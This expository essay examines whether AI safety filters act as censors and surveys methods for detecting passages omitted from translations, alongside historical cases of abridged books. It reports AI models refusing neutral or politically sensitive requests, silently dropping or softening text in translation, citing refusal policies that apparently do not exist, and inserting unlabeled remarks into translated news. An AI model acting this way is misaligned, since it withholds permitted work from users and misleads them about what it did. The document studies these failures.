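**Preventing harm.** Safety filters exist to protect people, and in some cases they do. State censors make the same claim, so the claim alone can't settle whether a filter is a censor, though their misuse of it doesn't make it false. Ruo and colleagues found that some of the Chinese rules were aimed at sellers of ketamine and methamphetamine, and one was about making simple bombs from gunpowder. These rules would also fit in an American safety filter.

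Judging individual rules therefore makes more sense than judging whole systems. Under the broad definition, a rule that withholds bomb instructions and one that withholds a report of a bombing are both censorship, but only the first has a good justification, because the report doesn't tell readers how to make a bomb.

So safety filters are censors in the broad sense but mostly not in the narrow one. The broad sense also covers parental controls and office spam filters whose rules the staff did not choose, and hardly anyone objects to those. Calling a safety filter a censor in this sense therefore describes what it does to readers but doesn't show that it is wrong.

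### Can a test reveal a political motive?

Companies rarely explain individual refusals, so researchers have tried to infer the motive from models' behaviour. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, try to distinguish political censorship from other kinds of refusal. They assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, based on tweets that X had removed or withheld and on questions that Chinese models tend to refuse. A second version of each prompt kept only the topic and asked whether the model could answer questions about it. For instance, a request to undermine the "One China" principle became a neutral question about Taiwan's diplomacy.

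The reasoning is that a safety measure should object to a harmful request but not to the topic. If *R* is the refusal rate for the original prompts and *C* the rate for the neutral versions, the share of refusals that disappears is

*S* = 1 − *C*/*R*.

GPT-4o refused 37.4 percent of the original prompts and 7.0 percent of the neutral ones, so *S* is 0.81. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 32.5 to 0.9 percent, which gives 0.97. The rate for a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had retrained fell only from 25.8 to 11.8 percent, which gives 0.54. The retrained model refused fewer of the pointed original prompts than Llama 3.3 70B but many more of the neutral prompts on the same topics, which is what one would expect if the retraining had made certain subjects taboo.

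Yadav and colleagues count any refusal of a neutral prompt as censorship and conclude that most of the models censor to some degree. This goes too far, because their test shows whether a model avoids a topic but doesn't identify the reason. A filter that reacts to vocabulary will also reject a harmless question about a violent subject, with no political motive behind it.

Their result for Llama 3.1 8B is weaker still. They report that it refused 26.7 percent of the neutral prompts and list it among the models that actively censor. But that figure excludes the 87 percent of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Outright refusals made up 3.5 percent of all replies.

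Liu and colleagues used a more direct method, giving ten models versions of the same political request set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. A generally cautious model should treat all three alike. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. These models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests that only expressed opinions, even when the people were to gather peacefully in support of the government. This matches what political scientists have found about Chinese censorship of social media, which tolerates a good deal of criticism but tries to stop crowds from forming.

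The same experiment would work for translation. A tester could submit the sentence "The officer beat him with an iron bar until he was dead" in three versions, with an Austrian, a Chinese and an American officer. If the filter withholds all three, it is reacting to the beating, but if it withholds only the Chinese version, it is protecting someone's reputation.

Even a lopsided pattern of refusals would not by itself show political intent. In the study by Noels and colleagues, DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often about Chinese figures, and Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Both patterns favour the developers' home countries. But Google may have been worried about errors where most of its customers would notice them. An order from the US government to protect American politicians seems a less plausible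 explanation.

### Political refusals by Western models

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, made the distinction between American safety and Chinese censorship less clear. It reports tests of ten models from six companies, five of them American. The Board is a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, and one of the models tested was Meta's.

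The researchers asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the leaders and governments of ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the first group and 14 percent of those about the second. The requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

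The researchers had switched off the cloud providers' safety filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. The Board could not establish the cause. It lists biases in the training data, side effects of safety training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, and says the result could amount to "censorship-by-proxy" whether or not anyone intended it. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026) reports that academics who examined state-influenced training data in a separate *Nature* study likewise found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

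A well-meant safety rule could produce the same pattern. A model trained to avoid putting people in danger might refuse to write a flyer against the Thai king because Thai protesters go to prison for criticizing him. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, their responses often mentioned the risk to the protester. If that is the reason for the refusals, a rule meant to protect the king's critics has the effect of enforcing Thai law against them, even in Brisbane, where Thailand cannot enforce it.

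Models may refuse to translate an existing flyer less often than they refuse to write a new flyer or limerick, because translation is less demanding. But a translator who works on Thai opposition leaflets still has more reason to check for missing passages than one who works on Chilean leaflets.

### Comparing filters, Chinese translators and human censors

The table compares a typical safety filter with the Chinese services of 2023 and the censorship office in Franco's Spain.

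| | Safety filter | Chinese translation services | Spanish state censor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The provider, and the developer who picks the settings | The provider, under laws that punish it for letting too much through | A government office |
| Motive | To prevent harm and avoid blame | To obey the law, which protects the Communist Party's rule | To protect the regime, the Church and public morals |
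| Target | Violence, sex, hatred, dangerous instructions | Party leaders, dissidents, Falun Gong, Tiananmen | Attacks on the regime or religion, and sexual immorality |
| Visibility | A signal to the software, but often nothing for the reader | An error at Alibaba, a blank at Bing, usually a silent gap elsewhere | The publisher knew, but the audience usually didn't |
| Appeal | Try again, change the settings or complain to the provider | Reword the passage or try another service | Submit a revised text and bargain |

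Safety filters differ most from the other two in motive and target. Their visibility is closest to that of Baidu and Youdao. A reader who has only the translation could not tell which kind of system had removed a sentence.

Spanish censorship offered a better route of appeal than a safety filter does. Pemán had to damage Greene's comedy to get it staged, but he was dealing with people who had read the play and written down their objections. A filter returns a score or an error code. Trying again is quicker than petitioning a ministry, but the user can only hope that the same rule will produce a different result.

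Another obstacle, Liu and colleagues point out, is that only the user who receives a refusal sees it, whereas researchers can find and count the posts that a social media company deletes. Even that user may not notice a silent omission, and people can't contest a decision they don't know about.

Language models often explain their refusals instead of returning only an error code, but the Oversight Board found these explanations unreliable. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, but wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles without mentioning it. As far as the Board could tell, the policy did not exist, so a user who complained about it would have no actual rule to appeal against.

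## How missing passages are detected

The oldest way to find an omission is to read the source text and the translation side by side, which takes time and a reader who knows both languages. PEN America's chapter "No One is Checking" is about undetected cuts in Chinese translations.

### The Chinese edition of *Living History*

In August 2003 Yilin Press, a publisher owned by the Chinese government, released a Chinese translation of Hillary Clinton's memoir *Living History*. It sold 200,000 copies in just over a month. A Yilin official told a Beijing newspaper that the translation kept 99.9 percent of the original.

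*Clinton 'History' Doesn't Repeat Itself in China* (Kahn, 2003), a New York Times report, described how Yilin had cut or reworded most of what Clinton wrote about China, including her remark that she was "haunted by the events at Tiananmen". Yilin had also cut a paragraph criticising China for not broadcasting one of her speeches, and it did not mark any of the changes in the book.

Clinton learned of the cuts from the newspaper. Her American publisher, Simon & Schuster, accused Yilin of breaking a contract that allowed only the changes needed for "a competent and idiomatic translation". It demanded a recall and posted the missing passages online. According to CBS News' *China Puts Hillary's Book On Diet*, the web page showed them in English and Chinese, with the changes in red. CBS reported at least ten altered or deleted segments in the 466-page book.

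Liu Feng, a senior editor at Yilin, called the changes "technical" and refused to recall the book, according to Publishers Weekly's *Feud over Living History*. Liu conceded that Yilin should have told Simon & Schuster, and blamed the rush to beat pirated editions. Three months of negotiation followed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China loses rights to Clinton book* (2003). Publishers Weekly's *S&S Nixes Chinese Living History* (2004) reported that Yilin offered to restore only some of the passages and that Simon & Schuster ended Yilin's rights to the book.

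Reading both versions also exposed passages that had been altered rather than removed. Clinton described Harry Wu as a human rights activist who had spent 19 years as a political prisoner. The Chinese edition describes him only as someone "prosecuted for espionage and detained awaiting trial". This method is limited because few books get such close attention, and this one got it only after becoming a bestseller.

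### A program that compares books

*Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* (Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr, 2023) presents a prototype meant to reduce the work of comparing a translation with its original. It checks a Chinese translation of an English book in five steps.

1. Google's translator turns the Chinese text back into English.
2. A language model converts each paragraph of both English texts into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
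3. The program compares every paragraph of one text with every paragraph of the other. It ignores weak resemblances and picks the set of one-to-one matches with the highest total similarity.
4. It does the same for the sentences within each pair of matched paragraphs.
5. It flags original sentences without a match as possibly cut and weakly matched ones as possibly altered. A person then checks the flags.

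The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The team tried the program on one chapter of Sabina Knight's *Chinese Literature: A Very Short Introduction*. The program flagged 5 paragraphs and 31 sentences as missing, counting a sentence more than once if it covered several topics. Fourteen of the 31 concerned Gao Xingjian, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2000, and one was about book censorship. Streisand and colleagues give no figure for cuts that the program missed.

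A common false alarm occurs when a translator splits one sentence into two. For example, if "Wear whatever you want, don't wait until you are my age" becomes two sentences, the program matches one half and marks the other as missing. One suggested fix is to join an unmatched sentence to its neighbour and check whether the similarity rises.

When this method is used on machine translations, the choice of tool for the first step matters. A language model with a safety filter might drop passages that the original translation had kept when translating the text back. A dedicated translator is less likely to do this.

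### Measuring length

Another check takes less computation because it ignores the meaning of the text. The program divides the length of the translation by the length of the source text and compares the result with the usual ratio for that pair of languages. An empty reply gives a ratio of zero.

The invented witness statement about the farm has 54 words in the full English version and 42 without the mention of the killing. A length check should catch that 22 percent drop. But in a document of 200 similar sentences, one missing sentence shortens the text by about half a percent, and two good translators can easily differ by more than that. If Yilin's figure of 99.9 percent was right, no check on the overall length of *Living History* would have found the cuts. The program therefore has to measure the length of each sentence or paragraph separately.

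Comparing text lengths also fails to detect a missing passage when other text replaces it. The refusal "I can't help with descriptions of graphic violence" has eight words, only four fewer than the sentence it replaces.

### Aligning sentences

Sentence alignment matches each sentence of the source text to the sentence or sentences that translate it. Modern versions use multilingual embeddings, which place a Spanish sentence close to its English translation, so the text doesn't have to be translated back first.

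*Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker of this kind. It works through both texts in order and can match one sentence to several, which avoids the false alarm about split sentences. It can also leave a sentence unmatched, which incurs a penalty. If the penalty is too high, the program forces unrelated sentences together, and if it is too low, the program splits up good pairs. The checker therefore starts with a high penalty and lowers it in small steps until the number of unmatched sentences jumps, then goes back one step.

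To test the checker, the team deleted 10 percent of the sentences from translations in three language pairs. It flagged 5.8 percent as unmatched, compared with 0.7 percent when nothing was missing. Even if every flag was correct, it missed roughly four in ten of the deleted sentences. An older tool did much worse, flagging 2.1 percent.

An unmatched sentence also doesn't prove that a safety measure removed it. Wang and colleagues had seven open models translate a Chinese book in pieces. Most of the models lost or invented much more text once the pieces grew to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One model, EuroLLM, summarised the longer pieces instead of translating them.

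### Finding gaps inside a sentence

Sentence alignment can miss a lost phrase, because the rest of the sentence still matches. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, looked for such phrases with an ordinary translation model. Given a source sentence *X*, the model can calculate how probable each word of a translation *Y* is. The score is the average of the logarithms,

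score(*Y* | *X*) = (1/|*Y*|) Σ log p(*yᵢ* | *X*, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁),

where |*Y*| is the number of words or word pieces in the translation.

The program deletes one phrase from the source sentence and recalculates the translation's score. If the score rises, the phrase is probably missing from the translation. In one example, a German translation leaves out "after landing". Its score rises when the program deletes those two words from the English, because the German is a better translation of the shortened sentence than of the full one.

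For English to German, 22 percent of the sentences that the method flagged had an omission, and it caught 19 percent of the sentences with omissions. For Chinese to English, the figures were 26 and 62 percent. False alarms were common where sentence structure differs between the two languages. But the method found some errors that three human raters had all missed, so it could help an editor who was going to read the translation anyway.

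The same research group later matched words across whole documents in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026). They compared the embedding of each source word with those of all the words in the translation. A word's omission score is 1 minus its highest similarity, so a word with no close counterpart scores high.

In a long document, this simple version can miss omissions because a word such as "officer" may be matched to text several pages away. The new method first matches large blocks of text, then smaller ones, and then looks for each word only inside the matching area. On English–German translations it reached a ROC AUC of 0.867, which means an omitted word had an 86.7% chance of scoring higher than a translated one. Guessing would give 50%, or 0.5. For Japanese–Chinese it reached 0.788. The method is accurate enough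 to show an editor where to look first, but not to certify that a translation is complete.

### Asking a language model what is missing

A simpler method would be to give a chatbot both texts and ask what is missing. Streisand and colleagues tried this once with ChatGPT, on a two-sentence passage, and it correctly identified what was missing. It suggested censorship and a wish to be concise as possible explanations.

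Missing passages are harder to detect in longer texts. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could tell what someone had removed from a document, and the models performed poorly. They did worse when less was missing, so a single lost sentence is particularly hard to detect. They did much better when placeholders marked the gaps.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar weakness in another task. Models reviewed lists of correct answers after researchers had added wrong entries or removed right ones. Two of the models caught 71 and 86 percent of the wrong entries but only 10 and 15 percent of the removals. A larger model caught 38 percent of the removals but also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each complete list.

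These tests did not involve translation, and newer models may do better. Still, Wastl and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini matched words fairly well within single sentences for some language pairs but failed almost completely on whole documents. Asking a model about one source sentence at a time therefore seems safer than asking whether anything is missing from a chapter. The checking model may also refuse to discuss the passage.

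### Quality scores and a missing sentence

Developers often judge translations with automatic scores such as COMET, which usually runs from 0 to 1, and MetricX, which rates errors on a scale from 0 to 25. Some versions compare the translation with a human one. Others, known as quality estimation metrics, need only the source text and the translation, so they suit documents that nobody has translated before.

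Automatic quality metrics do not reliably detect missing passages, with or without a human translation for comparison. Wang and colleagues removed one or two sentences from longer translations and found that MetricX had limited sensitivity to the loss in both cases. *M²PO* (2025) reports that quality scores are also unstable when a translation covers only part of its source.

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) found that COMET gave empty translations average scores between about 0.3 and 0.5. For most language pairs, roughly one empty translation in 400 scored higher than a real system's translation of the same sentence.

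How empty lines are handled can determine whether an omission shows up at all. Suppose a document has twenty sentences, and nineteen of the translations score 0.85 each while one is missing.

| What the program does with the gap | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as zero | (19 × 0.85 + 0) / 20 | 0.81 |
| Lets COMET score the empty line, here at 0.335 | (19 × 0.85 + 0.335) / 20 | 0.82 |
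| Drops it before scoring | (19 × 0.85) / 19 | 0.85 |

In the last case, the incomplete translation gets the same score as a complete one. Many programs routinely drop empty lines, so this mistake is easy to make.

When one of a document's twenty sentences is missing from the translation and the other nineteen average 0.85, counting the gap as zero lowers the average to 0.81. This is better than ignoring the gap, but a complete and slightly clumsier translation would get the same score. In a document of 200 sentences, one gap would lower the average only from 0.85 to 0.846. Wang and colleagues count each unmatched sentence as zero and also report the share of sentences that are unmatched. In the twenty-sentence example that share is 5 percent, which is much harder to overlook than a slightly lower average.

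### Detecting refusals

If a safety measure caused the gap, the service may have returned a code that reports it. These codes are the most direct evidence, but programmers need to know what they mean to write software that detects them. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes returned a safety error that was not listed in OpenAI's API documentation. DeepSeek labelled its blocks as invalid requests although the requests were correctly written, so a programmer might well look for a bug instead.

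When a model declines in its own words, no code marks the refusal, so many programs search the reply for phrases such as "I can't provide". Dai and colleagues made their phrase lists by reading each model's first set of replies. They needed almost entirely new phrases when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, and separate ones for DeepSeek in Chinese.

Keyword lists are especially unreliable for detecting refusals in translation, because a model asked for Swahili may refuse in Swahili. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a safety filter, reports such a case from translating harmful and harmless prompts into dozens of languages as training data. An English phrase list missed the refusal, which ended up in the data as a harmless prompt.

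They now compare replies with known refusals by meaning. An embedding model converts each reply *y* into numbers and compares it with 16 stored refusals *r*₁ to *r*₁₆, some of them not in English. The program discards the reply if

max cos(*y*, *rₖ*) > 0.72.

Refusals in various languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so any threshold between those ranges would separate the two.

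The developers' translations were short, however, with a median of 51 tokens. A refusal at the end of a long chapter would affect the embedding of the whole reply less, so a program should check long replies in pieces. It should also check the source text, since a character in a novel may say "I'm sorry, I can't help you".

Another option is a classifier trained to recognise refusals. *Translate, then Detect* used one called Minos, which estimates the probability that each reply is a refusal.

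Some failed translations don't look like refusals. More than 27 percent of one provider's Yoruba output for *HaloGuard 1.0* consisted of repetitive loops, which the developers caught by counting repeated words. A refusal detector also won't catch the omission if a model translates a paragraph but silently skips one sentence.

### Asking a model to repeat the text

Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles, which avoided the difficulties of judging a translation. The correct reply is the article itself, so any missing word is an error. But they based their published refusal rates on error codes and refusal phrases, not on a word-by-word comparison.

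The rates therefore leave out replies that fail without an open refusal. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead described the island as an "inalienable part of China". Other replies summarised the article, offered a version without the graphic parts or stopped partway through. The team made 100 separate requests for GPT-4.1 to repeat the article on abortion. It openly refused 88 of them and failed in one of these less obvious ways on the other 12.

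A simple program for comparing files would have caught all 100. A translator could use the same test by asking the model to repeat the source text before translating it, then checking the translation of any passage missing from the copy. Dai and colleagues didn't test whether the passages a model fails to repeat are also the ones it fails to translate, so a perfect copy would not guarantee a complete translation.

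### Why softening escapes

Suppose the model translates the killing in the witness statement as "The officer assaulted him, and he died." The translation still has five sentences, each matched to one in the source, and contains no refusal. A method that compares single words might detect that the iron bar is missing. It would be less likely to detect a softer word that still has a counterpart in the source, such as "hit" for "beat".

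Embeddings are poorly suited to catching softened translations because they are meant to give similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), researchers who deliberately remove abuse from text count a rewrite as successful if a classifier no longer labels it toxic and its embedding stays similar to the original's. A translation that softened a threat equally well would also pass a similarity check.

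Quality scores can miss small changes too. *REBEAL* (2026) planted errors in human translations and found that a leading score, xCOMET-XXL, missed a single wrong name in 38 percent of passages. A milder swear word is presumably no easier to detect than a wrong name. COMET gave Gemma's mild and blunt versions of the French wake-up almost the same score.

Tests for offensive language usually check whether a translation added any, rather than whether it removed any. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) subtracts the toxicity score of the source text from that of the translation and flags large increases. Softening makes the difference negative, so this test cannot flag it. Developers could also flag large decreases, but a classifier that reacts mainly to vocabulary would still miss a threat if the translation weakened it without removing any rude words.

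*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a direct check for softening, in which a second language model compared each translation of a harmful prompt with the English and rejected any that weakened or sanitised it. In a trial with Amharic, however, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review had found accurate. The developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Even in the major European languages of the Swiss court benchmark, three model judges agreed little on what counted as softening.

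### What a reader without the source language can do

A reader who has only the translation can do little but look for awkward joins, like the stray "like that" in the Russian edition of Caldwell's novel. Shoppers at a Beijing bookshop told CBS News they had not known of any changes to *Living History*. They could read the missing passages only because Simon & Schuster had the English text and published what Yilin had left out.

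Having the source file makes omissions easier to detect, even for someone who cannot read it. The lawyer with the witness statement could count five sentences in the Spanish and four in the English, or run an alignment program. Someone who submits the text for translation can also add a marker line, as Citizen Lab did, to check whether the service processed everything.

The most useful step is probably to run the Spanish through a dedicated translator and compare the two English versions. The killing would then appear in only one of them. If one version said "assaulted" and the other "beat him with an iron bar", the lawyer would know something was wrong, but would still need someone who reads Spanish to say which was right.

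## What readers misunderstand when passages are missing

Most readers never check a translation against a second one, so they draw conclusions from the text they have. How wrong those conclusions are depends more on which passages are missing than on how much is missing.

### Why losing one subject is worse than losing text at random

Suppose a researcher at a human rights group uses a language model to translate 100 news reports from a war zone, 30 of which describe violence. A safety filter drops 60 percent of those 30 and 5 percent of the other 70. The table shows what is left on average.

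| Reports | Collected | Dropped | Left | Share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 30 | 18 | 12 | 15% |
| Other | 70 | 3.5 | 66.5 | 85% |
| All | 100 | 21.5 | 78.5 | 100% |

The researcher finds violence in 15 percent of the translated reports, half the true share. If the same number of reports had gone missing at random, about 30 percent of the rest would still describe violence.

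Let *v* be the true share of violent reports, *a* the fraction of them that the filter drops, and *b* the fraction of other reports that it drops. The share the researcher sees is

*v′* = *v*(1 − *a*) / [*v*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *b*)].

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of violent reports for each other report:

*v′*/(1 − *v′*) = *v*/(1 − *v*) × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

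In the example, the last factor is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, so the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.18. If the filter drops both kinds of report at the same rate, the factor is 1 and the share stays correct on average, no matter how much text it removes.

Collecting more reports doesn't help. Errors from random losses tend to shrink as a collection grows, but 10,000 reports filtered this way would still show violence in about 15 percent, and the researcher would be more confident in the wrong figure. Knowing how many reports are missing helps only a little. Anywhere from none to all of the 21.5 lost reports could have described violence, so the true share could be anything from 12 to 33.5 percent.

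If the filter treats reports from two regions alike, it multiplies the odds that a report is violent by 0.42 in both, and the more violent region still looks more violent. But filters and models don't treat all languages alike, as Llama's refusals of the Swiss rulings showed. Suppose 30 percent of the reports from each of two regions are violent, but the filter drops 60 percent of the violent reports in one region's language and only 10 percent in the other's. The researcher would find violence in 15 percent of the first region's reports and 29 percent of the second's, and might well conclude that the second region was twice as dangerous.

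Missing passages can also distort comparisons over time. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 suddenly became less likely to repeat text about Israel. If it also began omitting such text from translations, a news archive that relied on it would have shown a fall in coverage that never happened.

The arithmetic also applies to passages in a single book, such as Osman's memoir, where the gaps followed the plot. A cut can do further damage in an argument if it removes the evidence for a claim but leaves the claim.

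### *The Second Sex* in English

In *Le deuxième sexe* (1949), the French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir argued that societies treat men as the human norm and women as a deviation from it. The American publisher Alfred A. Knopf chose Howard Parshley to translate the book, a zoology professor who admired it but had never translated anything from French.

In *Rehabilitating Howard M. Parshley*, Bogic (2009) studied more than a hundred letters between Parshley and the publisher Knopf. Knopf's staff wanted a shorter and simpler book and told him to "cut, slash". Parshley replied that he could not cut the book that way without losing valuable material. In January 1950 he wanted to cut only two or three short passages from the second volume, though he thought many others could be condensed.

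The 1953 English edition of Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* left out 145 of the original 972 pages, almost 15 percent, according to Toril Moi's *The Adulteress Wife* in the London Review of Books. Bauer (2011) notes in *The Second Sex*, a review of the later translation, that nothing on the page marked the cuts.

The philosopher Margaret Simons appears to have been the first to compare the two texts systematically, in a 1983 article. She counted the words on several pages that Parshley had translated in full to get a ratio of French pages to English ones, then used it to predict how long each English chapter should be. When a chapter fell far short, she went through both versions to find the missing passages. Like other length checks, this method could easily miss a single dropped sentence.

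Bogic recounts that Simons found half of one chapter on history missing and a quarter of another. The names of 78 women were also missing, along with stories of medieval women who held important positions and an account of the violent struggle for women's rights in England. The second volume had lost about 60 pages of quotations, 35 of them from the chapter on married women, which Parshley had cut almost in half. He removed most of the extracts from Sophie Tolstoy's journals, Beauvoir's main illustration of how marriage can destroy a woman, but kept a passage from an Edith Wharton novel about a young man's doubts before his wedding.

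Simons accused Parshley of sexist selection, although she doubted that anyone had plotted to undermine the book. The letters support a more mundane explanation for the cuts, since Knopf wanted to save pages and make the book easier to read. But the formula for selective loss doesn't include motive. If a translator cuts women's testimony at a higher rate than men's, readers see too little of it, even if the translator was only in a hurry.

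### What critics blamed on Beauvoir

The clearest link between a cut and a particular reader involves the British sociologist Ann Oakley, who had read *The Second Sex* but did not refer to it in *The Sociology of Housework* (1974). The Beauvoir scholar Elizabeth Fallaize later listed everything Parshley had cut from the pages on housework. According to Bogic, Fallaize thought these cuts had probably led Oakley to believe, wrongly, that Beauvoir had paid little attention to the subject. This is reasonable, but it is an inference about what Oakley thought.

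Other critics thought Beauvoir careless and inconsistent. Moi argued in 2002 that the English edition was largely to blame, but her most telling examples are mistranslations rather than cuts. The American philosopher Drucilla Cornell wrote in 1998 that Beauvoir had advocated avoiding motherhood in the name of freedom. Moi traced this reading to elementary errors in French. In one sentence, Beauvoir says that women at present (*actuellement*) find it almost impossible to undertake motherhood in complete freedom. Parshley translated *actuellement* as "actually", so her complaint about France in 1949 reads as a claim about motherhood in general.

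Bauer gives an example in which Parshley nearly reversed Beauvoir's meaning. Beauvoir says that a woman does not see herself as she exists *pour soi*, a philosophical term for a being that shapes its own life through its choices. In Parshley's version, the woman fails to follow her "true nature in itself". He also softened Beauvoir's claim that women's condition has so far made it impossible for them to become geniuses, changing "impossible" to "practically impossible". Restoring all 145 pages would not have corrected these sentences, because they were mistranslated rather than cut.

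The cuts are harder to blame for the first American reviewers' complaints. Several called the book repetitious, but French reviewers had said the same of the full text. Dwight Macdonald objected that Beauvoir was posing as a scientific observer, but he may have been reacting to Knopf's publicity, which advertised the book as a scientific study. Beauvoir had warned in October 1949 against cutting "the detailed studies which make my writing vivid and convincing", and the missing evidence could have strengthened Macdonald's impression, though nobody can now measure by how much.

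Beauvoir's reputation improved after the deletions and errors in the translation became known. *Simone de Beauvoir The Second Sex* (2012) describes a shift towards more charitable and more philosophical readings while scholars were discussing these problems. The timing is consistent with the discussion having caused the shift, but feminist philosophy was also growing in those years, and scholars might have returned to the book anyway.

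Knopf's senior editor Ashbel Green said in 1988 that the abridgement had "in no way diluted" the impact of Beauvoir's thesis. He had a point about the thesis, since the English edition sold over a million copies and women who read it in the 1950s and 1960s often said that it had changed their lives. But these readers could not report what they had missed in pages they never saw. A reader who got the thesis without the history might reasonably have concluded that women had done little in the past worth recording.

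Beauvoir knew about some of the cuts and accepted most of those on the list Knopf sent her in early 1950, although Parshley may later have made more. In a 1985 interview with Simons, she said she had asked Parshley to state in a preface that she opposed the omissions, and that she did not believe he had. An English translation with the missing pages restored did not appear until 2009.

### The *Mein Kampf* of 1933

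The British publisher Hurst & Blackett published Adolf Hitler's *Mein Kampf* in October 1933 as *My Struggle*. In *The 'Mein Kampf Ramp'*, Stone (2008) explains that the translator, E. T. S. Dugdale, already had a version to offer, and that Hitler's German publisher insisted on further cuts. The result contained less than half of the original. The missing parts dealt especially with Hitler's foreign policy aims.

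Hitler's hatred of Jews was still plain in the abridged edition, as Emily Lorimer, a British translator who campaigned to make people take *Mein Kampf* seriously, said in her review. Readers therefore got a fair idea of what Hitler thought about Jews but a much poorer one of what he planned to do to Germany's neighbours. In October 1938 the art historian Arnold Hyde complained to the *Manchester Guardian* that readers of the 280-page *My Struggle* imagined they had read the 700-page *Mein Kampf*. He thought such an edition was more dangerous than having no translation, as in France, where Hitler had refused to authorise one.

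Hyde's further claim that the publisher had removed every sign of Germany's aggressive intentions was an exaggeration. Stone cites the historians James and Patience Barnes, who found that the abridgement made Hitler look less ridiculous to foreigners but kept his main ideas, including future expansion abroad. An attentive reader could still have found the threat, but the abridgement lacked most of the detail and perhaps the sense of how much expansion mattered to Hitler.

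American readers had a similar edition from Houghton Mifflin. Time magazine told them that it left out two thirds of the book, including Hitler's designs on central and eastern Europe. President Franklin Roosevelt had noticed the cuts much earlier. *Trial by Bookshelf* (hjlbooks) reports that in 1933 he wrote in his own copy that the translation was "so expurgated as to give a wholly false view" of Hitler.

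Roosevelt, Lorimer and Hyde all wrote about the gaps, which they noticed because they knew something of the German text. Readers who didn't know it were the most likely to be misled, but they had no reason to write to a newspaper about passages they had never heard of. The closest thing to evidence about these readers is Hyde's impression of what other people imagined.

The evidence that the abridgement was to blame for Britain's policy of appeasing Hitler is poor. hjlbooks notes that nothing shows that Stanley Baldwin or Neville Chamberlain, the prime ministers most closely associated with the policy, read even the short version. From 1936, readers could also buy a pamphlet on Hitler's foreign policy. Having the full text did not guarantee that readers would believe it, either. Stone points out that many Germans, who could read all of it, also thought the ideas in the book irrelevant.

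### Alan Cranston's answer

Alan Cranston, a young American journalist and later a senator, had read *Mein Kampf* in German. In the Los Angeles Times' *Court Halted Dime Edition of 'Mein Kampf'*, he recalled picking up the English edition in Macy's in New York in early 1939 and realising from its weight that it could not be the whole book. He dictated a new version from the German in about eight days. It filled 32 tabloid pages, cost ten cents and, by his account, sold half a million copies in ten days.

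Another American firm, Stackpole and Sons, planned to publish an unabridged translation and give Hitler's royalties to Jewish charities, according to a January 1939 newspaper report, *Royalties for Jews*. Houghton Mifflin sued both firms for copyright infringement. *The Capitol Dome*, a magazine on the history of the US Capitol, dates the complaint against Cranston's publisher to 26 April 1939. In July a court ordered that publisher to stop, and Cranston had to throw away another half a million copies.

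Cranston's tabloid edition cut the 270,000 words of *Mein Kampf* to 70,000, so it may well have been shorter than the abridgement it was meant to correct. He also selected by subject, but in the opposite direction, choosing the passages that showed Hitler at his worst. Readers of his edition would have overestimated how much of the book was about conquest and underestimated how much of it was tedious.

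Cranston, by contrast, told his readers that he had condensed the book. The full title, as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler's Own Book* (1939) records it, includes the words "Condensed with Critical Comments and Explanatory Notes". The foreword, which The Capitol Dome quotes, mentioned two unabridged editions that rival publishers had just released. Cranston's claim that "nothing important is omitted" was a matter of opinion, but anyone who suspected him of unfairness could buy one of those editions and check.

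### News with the bad parts left out

Cranston labelled his comments, but early tests of news translation by language models found that some models added comments without labels. The GDELT Project, which monitors online news in 65 languages, reported in *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* that models refused to translate some mainstream news articles, changed the tone of others and inserted remarks of their own.

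Even a small change of tone can mislead readers. "Bidenomics", a word the president's opponents often used with contempt, became "President Biden's economic policies", so an attack on him could read like a neutral report. At the other extreme, models rewrote Kremlin statements to praise the Ukrainian government and condemn Vladimir Putin.

Remarks that the model inserts could also mislead readers. In GDELT's illustration, the Russian government promises in a statement to stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis. The model translates this, then adds that the statement is false and is meant to justify an unprovoked invasion. Many readers would agree with the addition, but in the translation it appears to be part of the government's statement. An analyst looking for changes in Russian policy would take it for a major confession.

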